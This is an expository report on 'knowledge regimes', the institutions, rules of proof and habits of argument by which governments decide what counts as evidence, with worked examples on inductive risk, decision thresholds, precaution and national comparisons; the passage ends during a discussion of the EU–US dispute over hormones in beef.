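# Knowledge regimes: how governments decide which evidence counts, and how they weigh evidence of AI risk

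## What a knowledge regime is

A knowledge regime is the set of institutions, rules and habits of argument that determines which claims a government treats as evidence. Every government has one, even if nobody planned it. Ministries pay for some studies and turn others down, statutes set what regulators may consider, and officials learn on the job which arguments will satisfy a minister or hold up in court. The concept comes from political science and sociology, and it helps explain why countries with access to the same scientific journals adopt different policies, and why a sound finding can go unused for years. Governments now have to decide what counts as evidence about advanced artificial intelligence, including whether to count tests of AI systems, experts' forecasts and reports of accidents.

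### The narrow sense and the broad sense

The best-known definition comes from John Campbell, a sociologist at Dartmouth College, and Ove Pedersen, a political economist at the Copenhagen Business School. *The National Origins of Policy Ideas* (Campbell and Pedersen, 2014) applies the term to think tanks, political party foundations, ad hoc commissions and state research offices, together with the institutions that govern them. The book compares the United States, France, Germany and Denmark, and reports lasting national differences. In a related working paper, Campbell and Pedersen explain that they thought the term necessary because political economists had studied how countries organise policy-making and production, but had said little about the bodies that supply the data, theories and recommendations behind both.

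In *Policy ideas through the prism of knowledge regimes and framing*, a review of the book, Rozbicka (2015) lists the four types of organisation that this definition covers: private scholarly, private advocacy, party and state. Campbell and Pedersen leave out interest groups, arguing that they push ideas for paying clients and lack reliable research. Rozbicka replies that other scholars see little difference between many interest groups and the private advocacy organisations that the definition includes. She also points out that the book deals with the machinery that produces ideas, not why policymakers choose one idea over another.

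Both omissions matter for evidence of danger. The company that makes a product often holds the most data about its hazards, but it is not a policy research organisation. A finding from a respected institute may also have no effect because a rule bars the regulator from considering it. From here on, this report therefore uses "knowledge regime" in a broad sense that adds rules of proof and habits of argument to the organisations. An example of a rule of proof is a legal requirement that a regulator demonstrate harm before it restricts a product. An example of a habit of argument is a ministry's custom of trusting numbers over testimony.

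The closest published equivalent to a knowledge regime is the "evidence culture" that Bandola-Gill, Andersen and colleagues propose in *A matter of culture?* (2024) after reviewing research on evidence and policy. They look for this culture in formal rules and procedures, informal professional norms, and prevailing ideas of what "good" evidence is. They also mapped citations, starting from a search that returned 2,089 documents, and found that about 77 per cent stayed within the same cluster of literature. They use this separation to explain why health researchers, political scientists and students of environmental governance use different terms, including "knowledge regime", for related problems.

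The broad sense also resembles an older concept, the "regime of truth" of the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984). In *Power/Knowledge*, Foucault uses the phrase for the kinds of statement that a society accepts as true, the procedures it trusts for telling true from false, and the status of the people whose job is to say what is true. These are close to the rules, habits and institutions of the broad sense. But Foucault was describing whole societies, and he held that truth and power sustain each other and that the modern regime of truth was a condition of capitalism's development. Someone studying how governments use evidence can borrow his question about the rules without accepting the rest of his theory. *What is a 'Regime of Truth'?* (Lorenzini, 2013) traces a substantial shift in Foucault's concept between 1975 and 1980, when subjectivity became central to it, and the broad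 sense resembles the earlier version.

### Five points at which a finding can be lost or changed

An example shows how the parts of a regime work. Suppose an epidemiologist in an imaginary country suspects that a solvent used in factories to clean metal damages the kidneys. She proposes a ten-year study of 1,000 workers who handle it and 1,000 who do not. Suppose that, if she gets to run the study, 30 of the exposed workers and 20 of the others will develop kidney disease.

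The study needs a funder, and research councils, government departments, charities and the manufacturer each decide whether to pay for it. If they all decline, there is no finding, and a hurried official may later mistake the absence of studies for a sign of safety. A funder can also change the question, for instance by offering money for a six-month study of skin irritation instead. Bandola-Gill and colleagues call this kind of influence constitutive, because decisions about funding and publication shape which evidence exists.

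Control then passes to whoever can release the results. If a university ran the study, journal editors and reviewers decide whether to publish it, and they may reject a modest result about one solvent as uninteresting. If the manufacturer commissioned it, the company's managers and lawyers decide whether to publish the report, inform the regulator or withhold it, within the limits of disclosure law. They might also publish only an average across all exposed workers, even if most of the cases occurred among the few who handled the solvent daily.

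Once a study is published, the regulator's staff decide whether it is relevant, under rules that legislators wrote and judges interpret. The agency might accept only studies that follow a prescribed protocol, or its mandate might cover consumers but not workers. Less formal barriers exist too. Rozbicka cites the argument that expertise enters the policy process only when it fits the prevailing view of the problem. If the ministry thinks of the solvent as an air pollutant, data on workers' kidneys may not seem relevant.

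The agency's assessors and scientific advisers interpret the results. The disease rate is 3 per cent among exposed workers and 2 per cent among the others, a ratio of 1.5. Because there are so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of ratios that the data do not exclude by the usual statistical convention) runs from about 0.86 to 2.6. One adviser notes that the range includes 1, which would mean no effect, and reports that the study found no statistically significant harm. Another reports that the best estimate is a 50 per cent higher risk, or ten extra cases per thousand workers. Both have read the numbers correctly. Their disagreement also stems from the funding decision. With five times as many workers and the same disease rates, the interval would have run from about 1.2 to 1.9, and the first adviser could not have reported that the study found no statistically significant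 harm.

The minister, the head of the agency or the legislature decides whether to act, followed by the courts if the manufacturer sues. They may accept that the solvent causes disease and still leave it on sale because the substitute is expensive or the factories are in a marginal constituency. The US National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) stresses that hardly any decision-maker can apply research alone. Whether research is used depends on building coalitions, persuasion and settling conflicts between values, as well as on the information.

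Even small losses add up over such a sequence. If a finding had a four-in-five chance of surviving each point, and the points were independent, it would survive all five about one time in three. In practice they are not independent. A manufacturer that knows the agency accepts only one test protocol will pay for studies that follow it, so an admission rule at the third point affects which studies get funded at the start.

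### Evidence hierarchies and evidentiary standards

Two kinds of rule strongly influence which evidence is admitted and how it is interpreted. One is the evidence hierarchy, a ranking of study designs by how far people trust their results. The usual medical version puts systematic reviews, which gather and appraise all the studies on a question, at the top. Randomised trials come next, then observational comparisons such as the solvent study, then case reports and expert opinion. Trials rank high because they assign treatment at random, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. In the solvent study they may not, because the exposed workers may also have smoked more, for example.

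Bandola-Gill and colleagues found that health research often applies the hierarchy and treats systematic reviews as the best form of evidence for policy, while many writers in environmental research object that such rankings disparage indigenous, local and practical knowledge. The best-ranked study may also answer the wrong question. The National Research Council gives the case of a school district deciding whether to open charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. A national comparison would help the district less than a good guess about how one such school would do under local conditions.

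No ethics committee would let a researcher randomly assign workers to breathe a suspected poison for ten years, so the top levels of the hierarchy will have no direct evidence about the long-term harm of toxic substances to people. An official who uses the hierarchy to decide which studies to admit, rather than how much weight to give each one, will conclude for almost any poison that no good evidence exists.

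An evidentiary standard, by contrast, sets how strong the evidence must be before a government acts and who has to supply it. For example, a criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil court usually requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, so a defendant can be acquitted and still lose a suit for damages over the same events.

The solvent study leads to opposite decisions under two standards that both sound reasonable. Suppose the law lets the agency restrict a chemical only after the agency has shown a statistically significant increase in disease. The solvent then stays on sale, because the interval includes 1. But if the manufacturer must show before any sale that the solvent raises the disease rate by no more than a tenth, the solvent stays off the market, because the interval reaches 2.6. When data are thin, the party with the burden of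 proof loses. How much proof to require depends partly on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, a consideration that philosophers discuss under the name of inductive risk.

### What governments do with research

Governments do more with research than act on its findings. Carol Weiss, an American scholar of research and public policy, distinguished seven meanings of research use in a 1979 article, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Later writers usually reduce them to instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use. Pearson and Smith (2020), in *What does it mean to 'use evidence'?*, credit Weiss with beginning to separate those three in work from 1980.

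Instrumental use means that officials apply research directly to a decision. In the National Research Council's example, officials use a formula to convert the American census count into each state's number of seats in Congress. People who complain that governments ignore science generally have this kind of use in mind, and Weiss thought it rare. She thought it required a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, an issue that depends on information, and clear findings that arrive in time and do not offend strong political interests. She called the expectation that commissioned research would regularly meet these conditions "wildly optimistic". A later figure also suggests that such use is rare. According to the National Research Council, programmes under a federal scheme that tied money to proof of effectiveness received about $1.2 billion of a $670 billion budget for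 non-military discretionary programmes in fiscal 2011, less than 0.2 per cent.

Conceptual use occurs when research changes how people understand a problem. Weiss called this enlightenment and suspected that it was the most common way social research reaches policy. Long-run statistics on the pay of men and women are a plausible example. Such statistics do not imply a particular law, but they can lead a legislature to treat pay differences as a public problem, even if earlier legislatures regarded them as a private matter between worker and employer. Many of the ideas that spread this way are partial, oversimplified or wrong, and Weiss remarked that the result may resemble "endarkenment".

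Symbolic use means using research to justify a decision already made, or for some purpose unrelated to its content. Weiss described agencies that point to research to deflect criticism, or that fund academics who then defend the agency's budget before Congress. A minister who orders another review of the solvent to postpone a ban does much the same. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) treats tactical, political and symbolic use as one category, whereas the National Research Council separates the tactical citing of research in an argument from the ritual collection of information that nobody means to take seriously. The Council also sees some value in politicians citing research only to support what they already believe, because once one side argues from evidence, its opponents find that evidence harder to ignore, and over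 time more of the argument has to address it.

These uses are hard to tell apart in real cases. The minister's review, though meant to delay, may turn up something that changes how her officials think about solvents, which would make it both symbolic and conceptual. The National Research Council notes that officials often cannot say which use they made of a study. Some use research without knowing it. The William T. Grant Foundation mentions school districts that adopt a curriculum unaware that research supports it. Any count of how often governments use evidence therefore depends heavily on the definition of "use".

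### Selection is not the same as quality

Money, law and political interest help decide which findings reach a government, but explaining how a statement gains official standing leaves open whether it is correct. Some people conclude that no evidence is better than any other and that some simply has more powerful backers. Readings of Foucault sometimes lean that way. Carol Carpenter, for example, summarises his position as the view that what a society defines as truth is not really "true" but is knowledge that a political process has raised to that rank. Foucault's passage in *Power/Knowledge* is more guarded. He says there that by "truth" he means the rules for separating true from false and the power that goes with the label, rather than the truths that people discover and accept.

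The solvent case shows the difference between the two claims. If the manufacturer hides the study, that is a political fact, but it doesn't change how many workers fall ill. Weiss similarly distinguished two tests that people apply to research: a "truth test" of whether it is believable and accurate, and a "utility test" of whether it bears on their interests or agenda. The William T. Grant Foundation's *One more take on the conceptual use of research evidence* reports interviews in which virtually all the policymakers said that the power of research to persuade others guided what they selected and used. The interviews are good evidence that utility tests matter, but they don't show whether the research the policymakers passed over was accurate.

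Standards of quality are themselves products of a regime, as a more careful relativist would point out, since health researchers and environmental researchers grade the same material differently. But this supports less than the relativist needs, because people can still give reasons for and against a standard and check what it lets through. A factory worker's report that colleagues fell ill after the solvent arrived ranks low in the medical hierarchy, yet an investigator can compare it with sickness records to see whether it holds up. Bandola-Gill and colleagues point out that some environmental researchers who defend indigenous knowledge also want to apply standards of evidence to it. The complaint that politics has distorted the evidence also makes sense only if some evidence deserved better treatment than it got. A manufacturer with a weak case has more to gain from the view that all studies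 are equally suspect, because that view also casts doubt on the study that found kidney disease.

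## Theoretical arguments: why evidence alone does not settle policy

Suppose that nobody hid the solvent study, the agency accepted it as evidence, and the advisers read the numbers correctly. The minister still cannot decide from the study alone, because she must also judge how much risk of error to accept and whether the result holds in factories unlike those studied. Philosophers and political scientists have made several arguments about this gap between evidence and decision, some of which hold only in a narrower form than originally stated.

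### How sure is sure enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid value judgements even when acting purely as scientists. His argument assumes that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. Since no hypothesis is ever completely verified, they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Anyone would demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Statistical conventions involve the same judgement. At the customary 5 per cent significance level, a test of a harmless substance will wrongly indicate harm about one time in twenty, and according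 to a statistics textbook that Rudner quoted, the usual levels have no rigid theoretical justification.

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should assign probabilities and let other people decide what to do. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that inspectors have sampled for live virus. The evidence might justify injecting a pet monkey but not a child, and the hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" does not specify who will receive it. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all will serve the physician or the vet badly, but both can use the same probability to make their own decisions.

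Rudner had anticipated this argument, writing that to report a probability of p is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He also conceded that his account does not resemble ordinary science, since electrodynamics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their degree of confirmation.

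In practice, scientists make judgements about error long before they have a probability to report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Heather Douglas, 2000) showed this with a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. The toxicologists dosed rats for two years and then looked for tumours on slides of the females' livers. A pathologist reread the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven did so at the paper industry's request in 1990. The three readings gave different tumour counts. The seven pathologists could not readily agree on how to classify what they saw, so they took majority votes. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their reading.

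Treating every borderline growth as harmless misses some cancers and harms public health, while treating them all as malignant reports cancers that do not exist and harms industry. If pathologists do not know which rats received dioxin, such errors tend to affect the dosed and undosed groups equally. In this study they could tell, because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

Rats given the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats, which some scientists took as a sign that dioxin is harmless below a certain threshold. But with 50 rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate, which in a population of several million people would mean tens of thousands of extra cancers. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a threshold set their limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not,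 such as the United States. Larger studies would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost roughly $3 million in the 1990s.

Jeffrey's advice is still sound for the last step, when a scientist hands a result to people with different things at stake, but following it does not make the result free of value judgements. An expert who reports a 10 per cent chance of harm has already made choices like those of the pathologists, and a careful one would also report how different choices would change the figure. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that Rudner's critics had a point but defends Rudner's conclusion on pragmatic grounds for scientists who advise governments. Douglas sets a limit on that conclusion. The consequences of a mistake can affect how much evidence to demand, but they hardly matter if the mistake is very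 unlikely, and wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it.

### The price of acting and the price of waiting

Jeffrey used the standard criterion of rational choice, which is to take the action with the highest expected value. The same criterion gives a figure for how sure is sure enough. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, and L the loss it will cause if it is real and nobody acts. A rule costs C in any case and prevents a share e of the loss. Without the rule the expected loss is pL. With the rule it is C + p(1 − e)L. The rule is worth adopting if the second figure is smaller, which means:

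p > C / (eL)

Suppose the rule costs 10 units of money and prevents 80 per cent of the loss. An official who puts the loss at 500 should adopt the rule if the probability of the loss exceeds 10/400, or 2.5 per cent. A colleague who puts the loss at 50 should adopt it only if the probability exceeds 10/40, or 25 per cent. If both accept an expert estimate of 10 per cent, they will vote on opposite sides, and each can truthfully claim to follow the evidence. They may differ over the size of the loss for factual reasons, such as how many people would fall ill, or because one of them gives illness more weight against money. Some disputes over AI bills may have this form.

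More research can end such a disagreement only if it moves p far enough. A study that raised p to 40 per cent would give both officials reason to adopt the rule, and one that lowered it to 1 per cent would give both reason to drop it. If a study moved p only from 10 to 15 per cent, they would still disagree.

Research also takes time, and in debates about AI the choice between acting early and waiting for proof goes by the name of the evidence dilemma. Suppose that a study will settle within a year whether the hazard is real, and that the delay forfeits a share d of the loss that the rule could have prevented. Acting now is worth peL − C. An official who waits will adopt the rule only if the study confirms the hazard, so waiting is worth p[(1 − d)eL − C]. With p at 10 per cent, the values are:

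| Choice | Loss of 500 | Loss of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 30 | −6 |
| Wait, if delay forfeits 10% | 35 | 2.6 |
| Wait, if delay forfeits 50% | 19 | 1 |

For the first official, the two choices are equal when d is 22.5 per cent. Waiting then saves her an expected 9 (a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a needless cost of 10), but it also means failing to prevent an expected harm of 9 (22.5 per cent of 40). Her colleague should wait in both cases. They can therefore agree to wait for the study if the harm builds up slowly, even though they disagree about the rule itself.

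These figures assume that the study is free and perfect and that nobody can recover the rule's cost. If the study would miss a real hazard one time in five, waiting with d at 10 per cent would be worth 28 to the first official instead of 35, and she should act now. The possibility of repeal also favours early action. If the government could repeal the rule after a reassuring result and recover 80 per cent of its cost, acting now would be worth 37.2, and waiting would be better only if the delay forfeited less than 4.5 per cent of the preventable loss. With full recovery, waiting would never be better. Early action loses this advantage if the government fails to repeal the rule when it should, or if the rule stops the activity that the researchers needed to observe.

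### Whether a result will hold elsewhere

Officials often take the formula's value for e from a study of some other place. In *Will This Policy Work for You?* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright separates the claim that a policy works somewhere, which a good randomised trial can establish, from the claim that it will work for us. This is the problem of external validity, or whether a result holds outside the study that produced it. She and Jeremy Hardie developed the same argument for policymakers in their book *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012).

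Her main example is a nutrition project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined feeding and health measures with lessons for pregnant mothers on how to nourish their children. It covered districts with a rural population of about 9 million. World Bank evaluators credited this and other nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall in malnutrition there. A project in Bangladesh copied the model, but after six years Save the Children UK found as much malnutrition in the project areas as elsewhere, even though caregivers in the project areas knew more about childcare. Cartwright and Hardie attribute the failure partly to who controlled the food. In rural Bangladesh men usually did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law, not the mother, decided how to share out the food.

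Cartwright expresses the point in an equation for the outcome of each person in a study:

Y = a + bX + W

Here Y is the outcome, X is the policy, a is a starting level and W is the effect of other causes. The term b represents everything the policy needs to work, which she calls its support factors. A trial shows the average effect of X, which depends on the average of b among the people in the trial. The trial does not show how common the support factors are anywhere else.

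Suppose that lessons for mothers add one kilogram to a child's weight if the mother controls the food and nothing if she does not. The same lessons would then produce an average gain of 0.8 kilograms where 80 per cent of mothers control the food, but only 0.1 kilograms where 10 per cent do. Similarly, if e fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the first official's threshold would rise from 2.5 to 20 per cent, and a hazard with a 10 per cent probability would no longer justify her rule.

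Official guidance often addresses this problem by recommending evidence from similar settings. The US Department of Education told schools to look for successful trials in two or more typical settings, including schools like their own. Cartwright considers such advice vague and generally bad, because a school can resemble another in most respects and still lack the one condition that the policy needs. She also reports a warning from the founder of Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid mothers on condition that their children attended school and had their nutrition monitored. About thirty countries adopted similar schemes, but he expected them to fail in many of the places that wanted them, some of which lacked the clinics that families would have to visit. In *Bridging the Gap Between Research and Practice*, Joyce and Cartwright want researchers to work directly on predicting local results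 instead of hoping that enough trials will add up to a general law.

Trials are still necessary, since a policy that has worked somewhere is a safer choice than one that has never worked anywhere. Officials can also abuse this argument by claiming that conditions are different locally whenever they dislike a finding. Their objection deserves weight if they can name the support factor that the policy needs and show that it is missing. In Bangladesh, for example, someone could have found out before the project began who did the shopping.

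### When more research prolongs a dispute

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), Daniel Sarewitz argues that better science often drives people further apart when they disagree about values. Nature is complicated enough for each side to assemble accurate findings that support its position, a condition he calls an "excess of objectivity".

Scientists' training can affect how they judge the same evidence. In 2001 two ecologists reported that genes from genetically modified maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. A scientist who engineered crops dismissed the paper as worthless because of its laboratory methods. An ecologist who studied how genes move between plants also saw flaws in the methods but thought the first half of the paper was well supported. Sarewitz suggests that their disciplines had taught them to look for different things, and that a discipline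 can act like an inescapable conflict of interest.

Sarewitz also argues that uncertainty grows as more parties take an interest. At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a proposed storage site for nuclear waste, safety depended on how fast water moves through the rock. For over a decade, research sponsored by the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for developing the site, put the flow at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year. Under pressure from outside reviewers, the department drilled a tunnel, and 300 metres down scientists found traces of nuclear weapons tests that water had carried there in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then put the flow at 1 to 30 millimetres a year. Uncertainty had increased, as Sarewitz points out, but scrutiny from opponents had also improved the evidence by showing that the earlier confidence was misplaced. A government that relied on the earlier estimate would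 have approved a wetter site than it thought.

His broader claim is hard to test, because he mostly examines disputes that persisted. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (*Slate*, 2010) made a similar claim, that 20 years and $25 billion of government-sponsored research had left the argument over global warming more bitter than ever. But bitter arguments also attract research money, and nobody knows how this one would have gone without the research. Sarewitz noted in 2004 that the standard range for how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, had not changed in more than two decades. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4 °C. Research therefore reduced the uncertainty, but governments continued to argue about what to do, which supports a weaker version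 of his thesis.

His remedy is a "quiet period" in deadlocked controversies, during which anyone who made a scientific claim in a public forum would also have to declare their values and interests. He wants politicians to settle the conflict of values first, then direct research towards the goals they choose. But politicians cannot sensibly choose goals without some idea of what is possible and what it would cost, so the two tasks are harder to do in sequence than he implies.

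Sarewitz is more convincing when he argues that technical debate can exclude legitimate concerns. World Trade Organization rules let countries restrict genetically modified food only on the basis of scientific risk assessment. Yet in many European countries, most people surveyed would have refused such food even if they knew it was safe, cheaper and environmentally friendly. Their worries included the motives of multinational companies and the future of European farming, which a risk assessment does not cover. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the related argument that science is a poor substitute for political debate because scientific debates often exclude people without credentials.

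In *The Politics of Evidence* (2017), Justin Parkhurst distinguishes technical bias from issue bias. Technical bias occurs when people produce, select or interpret evidence in ways that break the rules of good science, as when a manufacturer publishes only the favourable half of its data on a solvent. Issue bias occurs when the choice of evidence steers a debate towards some concerns and away from others without anyone openly deciding that it should. A ministry can create issue bias without making any technical error if it commissions sound studies of what a solvent ban would cost factories but none of how the solvent affects workers' kidneys. Stricter scientific standards reduce technical bias, but they can increase issue bias, for instance when a rigid evidence hierarchy excludes subjects that researchers cannot study in a randomised trial.

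Both problems affect what experts should do when a government asks for help. Roger Pielke Jr., in *The Honest Broker* (2007), describes four roles. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in their use, and a science arbiter answers officials' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. An honest broker sets out a range of policies and their likely consequences, so that officials can choose according to their own values. Pielke thinks the first two roles suit situations where people share values and uncertainty is low. If a tornado may be approaching a building, everyone inside wants to survive, and a forecast is more or less enough for them to decide what to do. Abortion is his opposite case, because no amount of data will reconcile people who disagree about its morality.

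Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to experts who claim to be reporting the science while promoting a policy, a practice he calls stealth issue advocacy. Honest brokers also make value judgements, because they cannot list every possible policy and must decide which ones to include. A committee whose members hold different views is less likely than a single adviser to leave out an inconvenient option.

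Officials also have far less time than these theories assume. Paul Cairney, in *The Politics of Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2016), starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people can attend to only a small part of the information available to them. Policymakers therefore take shortcuts, relying on sources they already trust and on emotion, habit and firmly held beliefs. Cairney separates uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about a problem, from ambiguity, which exists when people can understand the same problem in several ways. More evidence can reduce uncertainty, but it will not by itself persuade a minister who regards the solvent as a matter of industrial competitiveness to treat it as a health problem. Scientists have to do the persuading, and Cairney accepts that this leaves them with an ethical question about how far to simplify or appeal to emotion.

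### When nobody can defend a probability

The threshold formula is of little use if nobody can defend a value for p, for instance because the event has never happened and experts have no agreed model of it. Jeffrey examined minimax, a method the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed for choosing without such probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example with a loss of 500, the worst outcome without the rule is 500. With the rule it is 110, which is the cost of 10 plus the 100 of damage that the rule does not prevent. Under minimax, the rule is worth adopting at any cost below 400, however far-fetched the hazard. Jeffrey thought this "an unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general policy. He believed that maximum caution was right under some conditions, but regretted that nobody had worked out what they were.

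The precautionary principle applies a similar idea to law and politics, but its versions differ widely. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, written by scientists, lawyers and activists, went further. It called for precautions against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and placed the burden of proof on the activity's proponents.

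Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known criticism of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He accepts the weak versions but argues that the strong ones forbid everything, including the precautions they are supposed to require. A country that bans a pesticide may suffer more malaria, and one that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. If the possibility of serious harm is enough to rule out an action, it rules out both the pesticide and the ban. In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers, especially vivid or unfamiliar ones, and overlook others.

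The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) by limiting when the principle applies, which partly supplies the conditions that Jeffrey had found missing. Gardiner took his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Under them, decision-makers should guard against the worst case if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic. Sunstein himself supports a principle of this kind for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate.

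This restriction answers the charge that the principle contradicts itself. A pesticide ban that might bring back malaria does not guarantee an acceptable minimum, so the restricted principle does not apply to it. However, the principle now covers few cases, and officials still need evidence to judge whether a threat is realistic, with the same risk of error as before. If catastrophe could plausibly follow with or without a rule, the restricted principle favours neither option, and officials have to compare rough probabilities instead.

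## How countries organise expertise and set rules for evidence

To find out why governments with access to the same studies adopt different policies, researchers have compared countries' advisory organisations and the rules their officials use to judge evidence.

### Four national systems of policy advice

Campbell and Pedersen compared the United States, France, Germany and Denmark over about thirty years, beginning in the 1970s, when stagflation (high inflation in a stagnant economy) discredited much of the advice governments had relied on. They used archives and interviews with senior staff at policy research organisations. *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* (Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, 2013) describes 101 interviews averaging 90 minutes. The researchers marked the transcripts with 60 codes for themes such as how an organisation did its research and why it had changed. Two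 people tested the codes on 11 transcripts. They agreed moderately well when working alone, and much better after discussing their differences.

In the United States, private money pays for much of the research, so organisations with views from across the political spectrum compete hard for funds (Shin 2016, *Book Review*). James W. Davis, reviewing Campbell and Pedersen's book in the German journal *Politische Studien*, traces this variety to the crisis of the welfare state in the 1970s and to changes in tax law that greatly increased private funding. As the parties polarised from the mid-1990s, the system entered what Campbell and Pedersen call a crisis of partisanship.

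After the Second World War the French state directed economic development, a policy known as dirigisme, and its own institutes supplied the analysis. Those institutes had little useful to offer on stagflation, and in the 1980s globalisation reduced the state's control over French firms. Campbell and Pedersen call this a crisis of ideas. The government responded by encouraging a wider range of research organisations, so even those outside the state developed with its support.

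Germany's system of expert advice developed from corporatism, in which the state, trade unions and employers' associations bargain over economic policy. The German Council of Economic Experts, founded in 1963, has five members, and by custom the unions and the employers each have a say in choosing one of them. Corporatist bargaining came under strain as unemployment rose after reunification in 1990. In 2002, with talks among the three sides stalled, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder asked a commission under Peter Hartz, a Volkswagen executive, to propose labour-market reforms.

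Danish research organisations negotiate with the state and interest groups, much as German ones do, but the central state does more of the coordinating, as in France. Danish parties of left and right found no ready answer in their ideologies to the problems of a global market. This ideological crisis seems to have made persuasion and consensus more important among advisers, even though they also competed more.

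Campbell and Pedersen (2015), in *Policy Ideas, Knowledge Regimes and Comparative Political Economy*, argue that people try to reform a knowledge regime when they conclude that it no longer serves the economy, and that existing institutions limit the form the reform can take. The reform may also fail. They do not rank the resulting regimes, concluding that there is "no best regime".

Around 2000 many governments favoured lower taxes and less state direction of the economy. Davis reports that each country's own organisations had produced these ideas, even where they matched those of other countries. The interviews did not support the common explanation that such ideas spread from one country to another. If different systems arrived at similar policies, the type of system may have affected how advisers produced and argued for ideas more than what they recommended.

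### Civic epistemology

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, focused more on how societies judge evidence than on organisations. Her book *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares biotechnology policy in the United States, Britain and Germany, with the European Union as a further case. Her term "civic epistemology" means the established practices by which a society tests claims to knowledge before relying on them for collective decisions.

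In Jasanoff's account, Americans start from distrust. Opposing parties attack each other's claims, often in court, so agencies protect themselves with numbers and formal analysis. The British place more trust in experienced people with a record of public service, and in evidence that anyone can see for themselves. Germans tend to trust a committee whose members represent the relevant institutions, and they treat its reasoned agreement as a sign of objectivity. The same report could satisfy officials in one country and look inadequate in another. For example, an American court might reject a British committee's judgement that a product is safe if no calculation supported it.

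These habits also affect which questions a government thinks it has to answer. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) uses abortion as an example, because its legal treatment influenced later rules on embryo research. The United States, Britain and Germany all allowed abortion in early pregnancy, but for different reasons. American law rested on a woman's constitutional right. Britain left the decision largely to doctors, and when Parliament lowered the time limit from 28 to 24 weeks in 1990, it followed a medical consensus, with hardly any debate about the status of the embryo. Germany's Constitutional Court held that an embryo has full human dignity from fertilisation, so abortion remained a crime, with exceptions for women who met conditions such as counselling.

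These reasons affected policy once scientists wanted embryos for research. Germany banned research that destroys embryos, while Britain licensed it up to 14 days after fertilisation. The US Congress refused to fund it but left privately funded work legal under federal law. A finding about the medical promise of embryonic stem cells would be relevant to a British licensing decision but not to the German objection, which did not depend on how useful the research was.

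The countries also disagreed about whether to regulate the process of genetic modification or its products. From the 1980s American policymakers rejected laws aimed at the process and assessed each product under existing categories, such as drugs or crops. The European Union's 1990 directives covered the process itself, although Jasanoff notes that the Union later moved partly towards the American approach. Under a product rule, as under the trade rules that Sarewitz criticised, general worries about altering genes count for little. *Regulatory diversity*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that policymakers in each jurisdiction claimed scientific authority for whichever course they preferred.

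### The dispute over hormones in beef

Many American farmers give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community banned this in stages during the 1980s, and in 1989 it also stopped importing meat from treated animals. The ban covered three natural hormones (oestradiol, progesterone and testosterone) and three synthetic ones. Under a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement that took effect in 1995, a country that wants food-safety rules stricter than international standards must base them on a risk assessment. If the scientific evidence is insufficient, the country may impose provisional restrictions while it looks for more.

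The US Food and Drug Administration considered residues of a natural hormone in meat safe if they added no more than 1 per cent to the amount produced daily by the people who make the least of it, who for oestradiol are boys before puberty. An expert committee of two United Nations agencies also judged the residues safe if farmers used the hormones properly. In 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, adopted standards for five of the six hormones, but only by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The close vote suggests that many governments did not treat the question as purely scientific.

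European officials started from the hazard that oestrogens can cause cancer, and in their view nobody had established a dose below which the hormones were harmless. They also wanted to count the risk that farmers would give too much hormone or inject the wrong part of the animal, whereas the American assessment was based on correct use.

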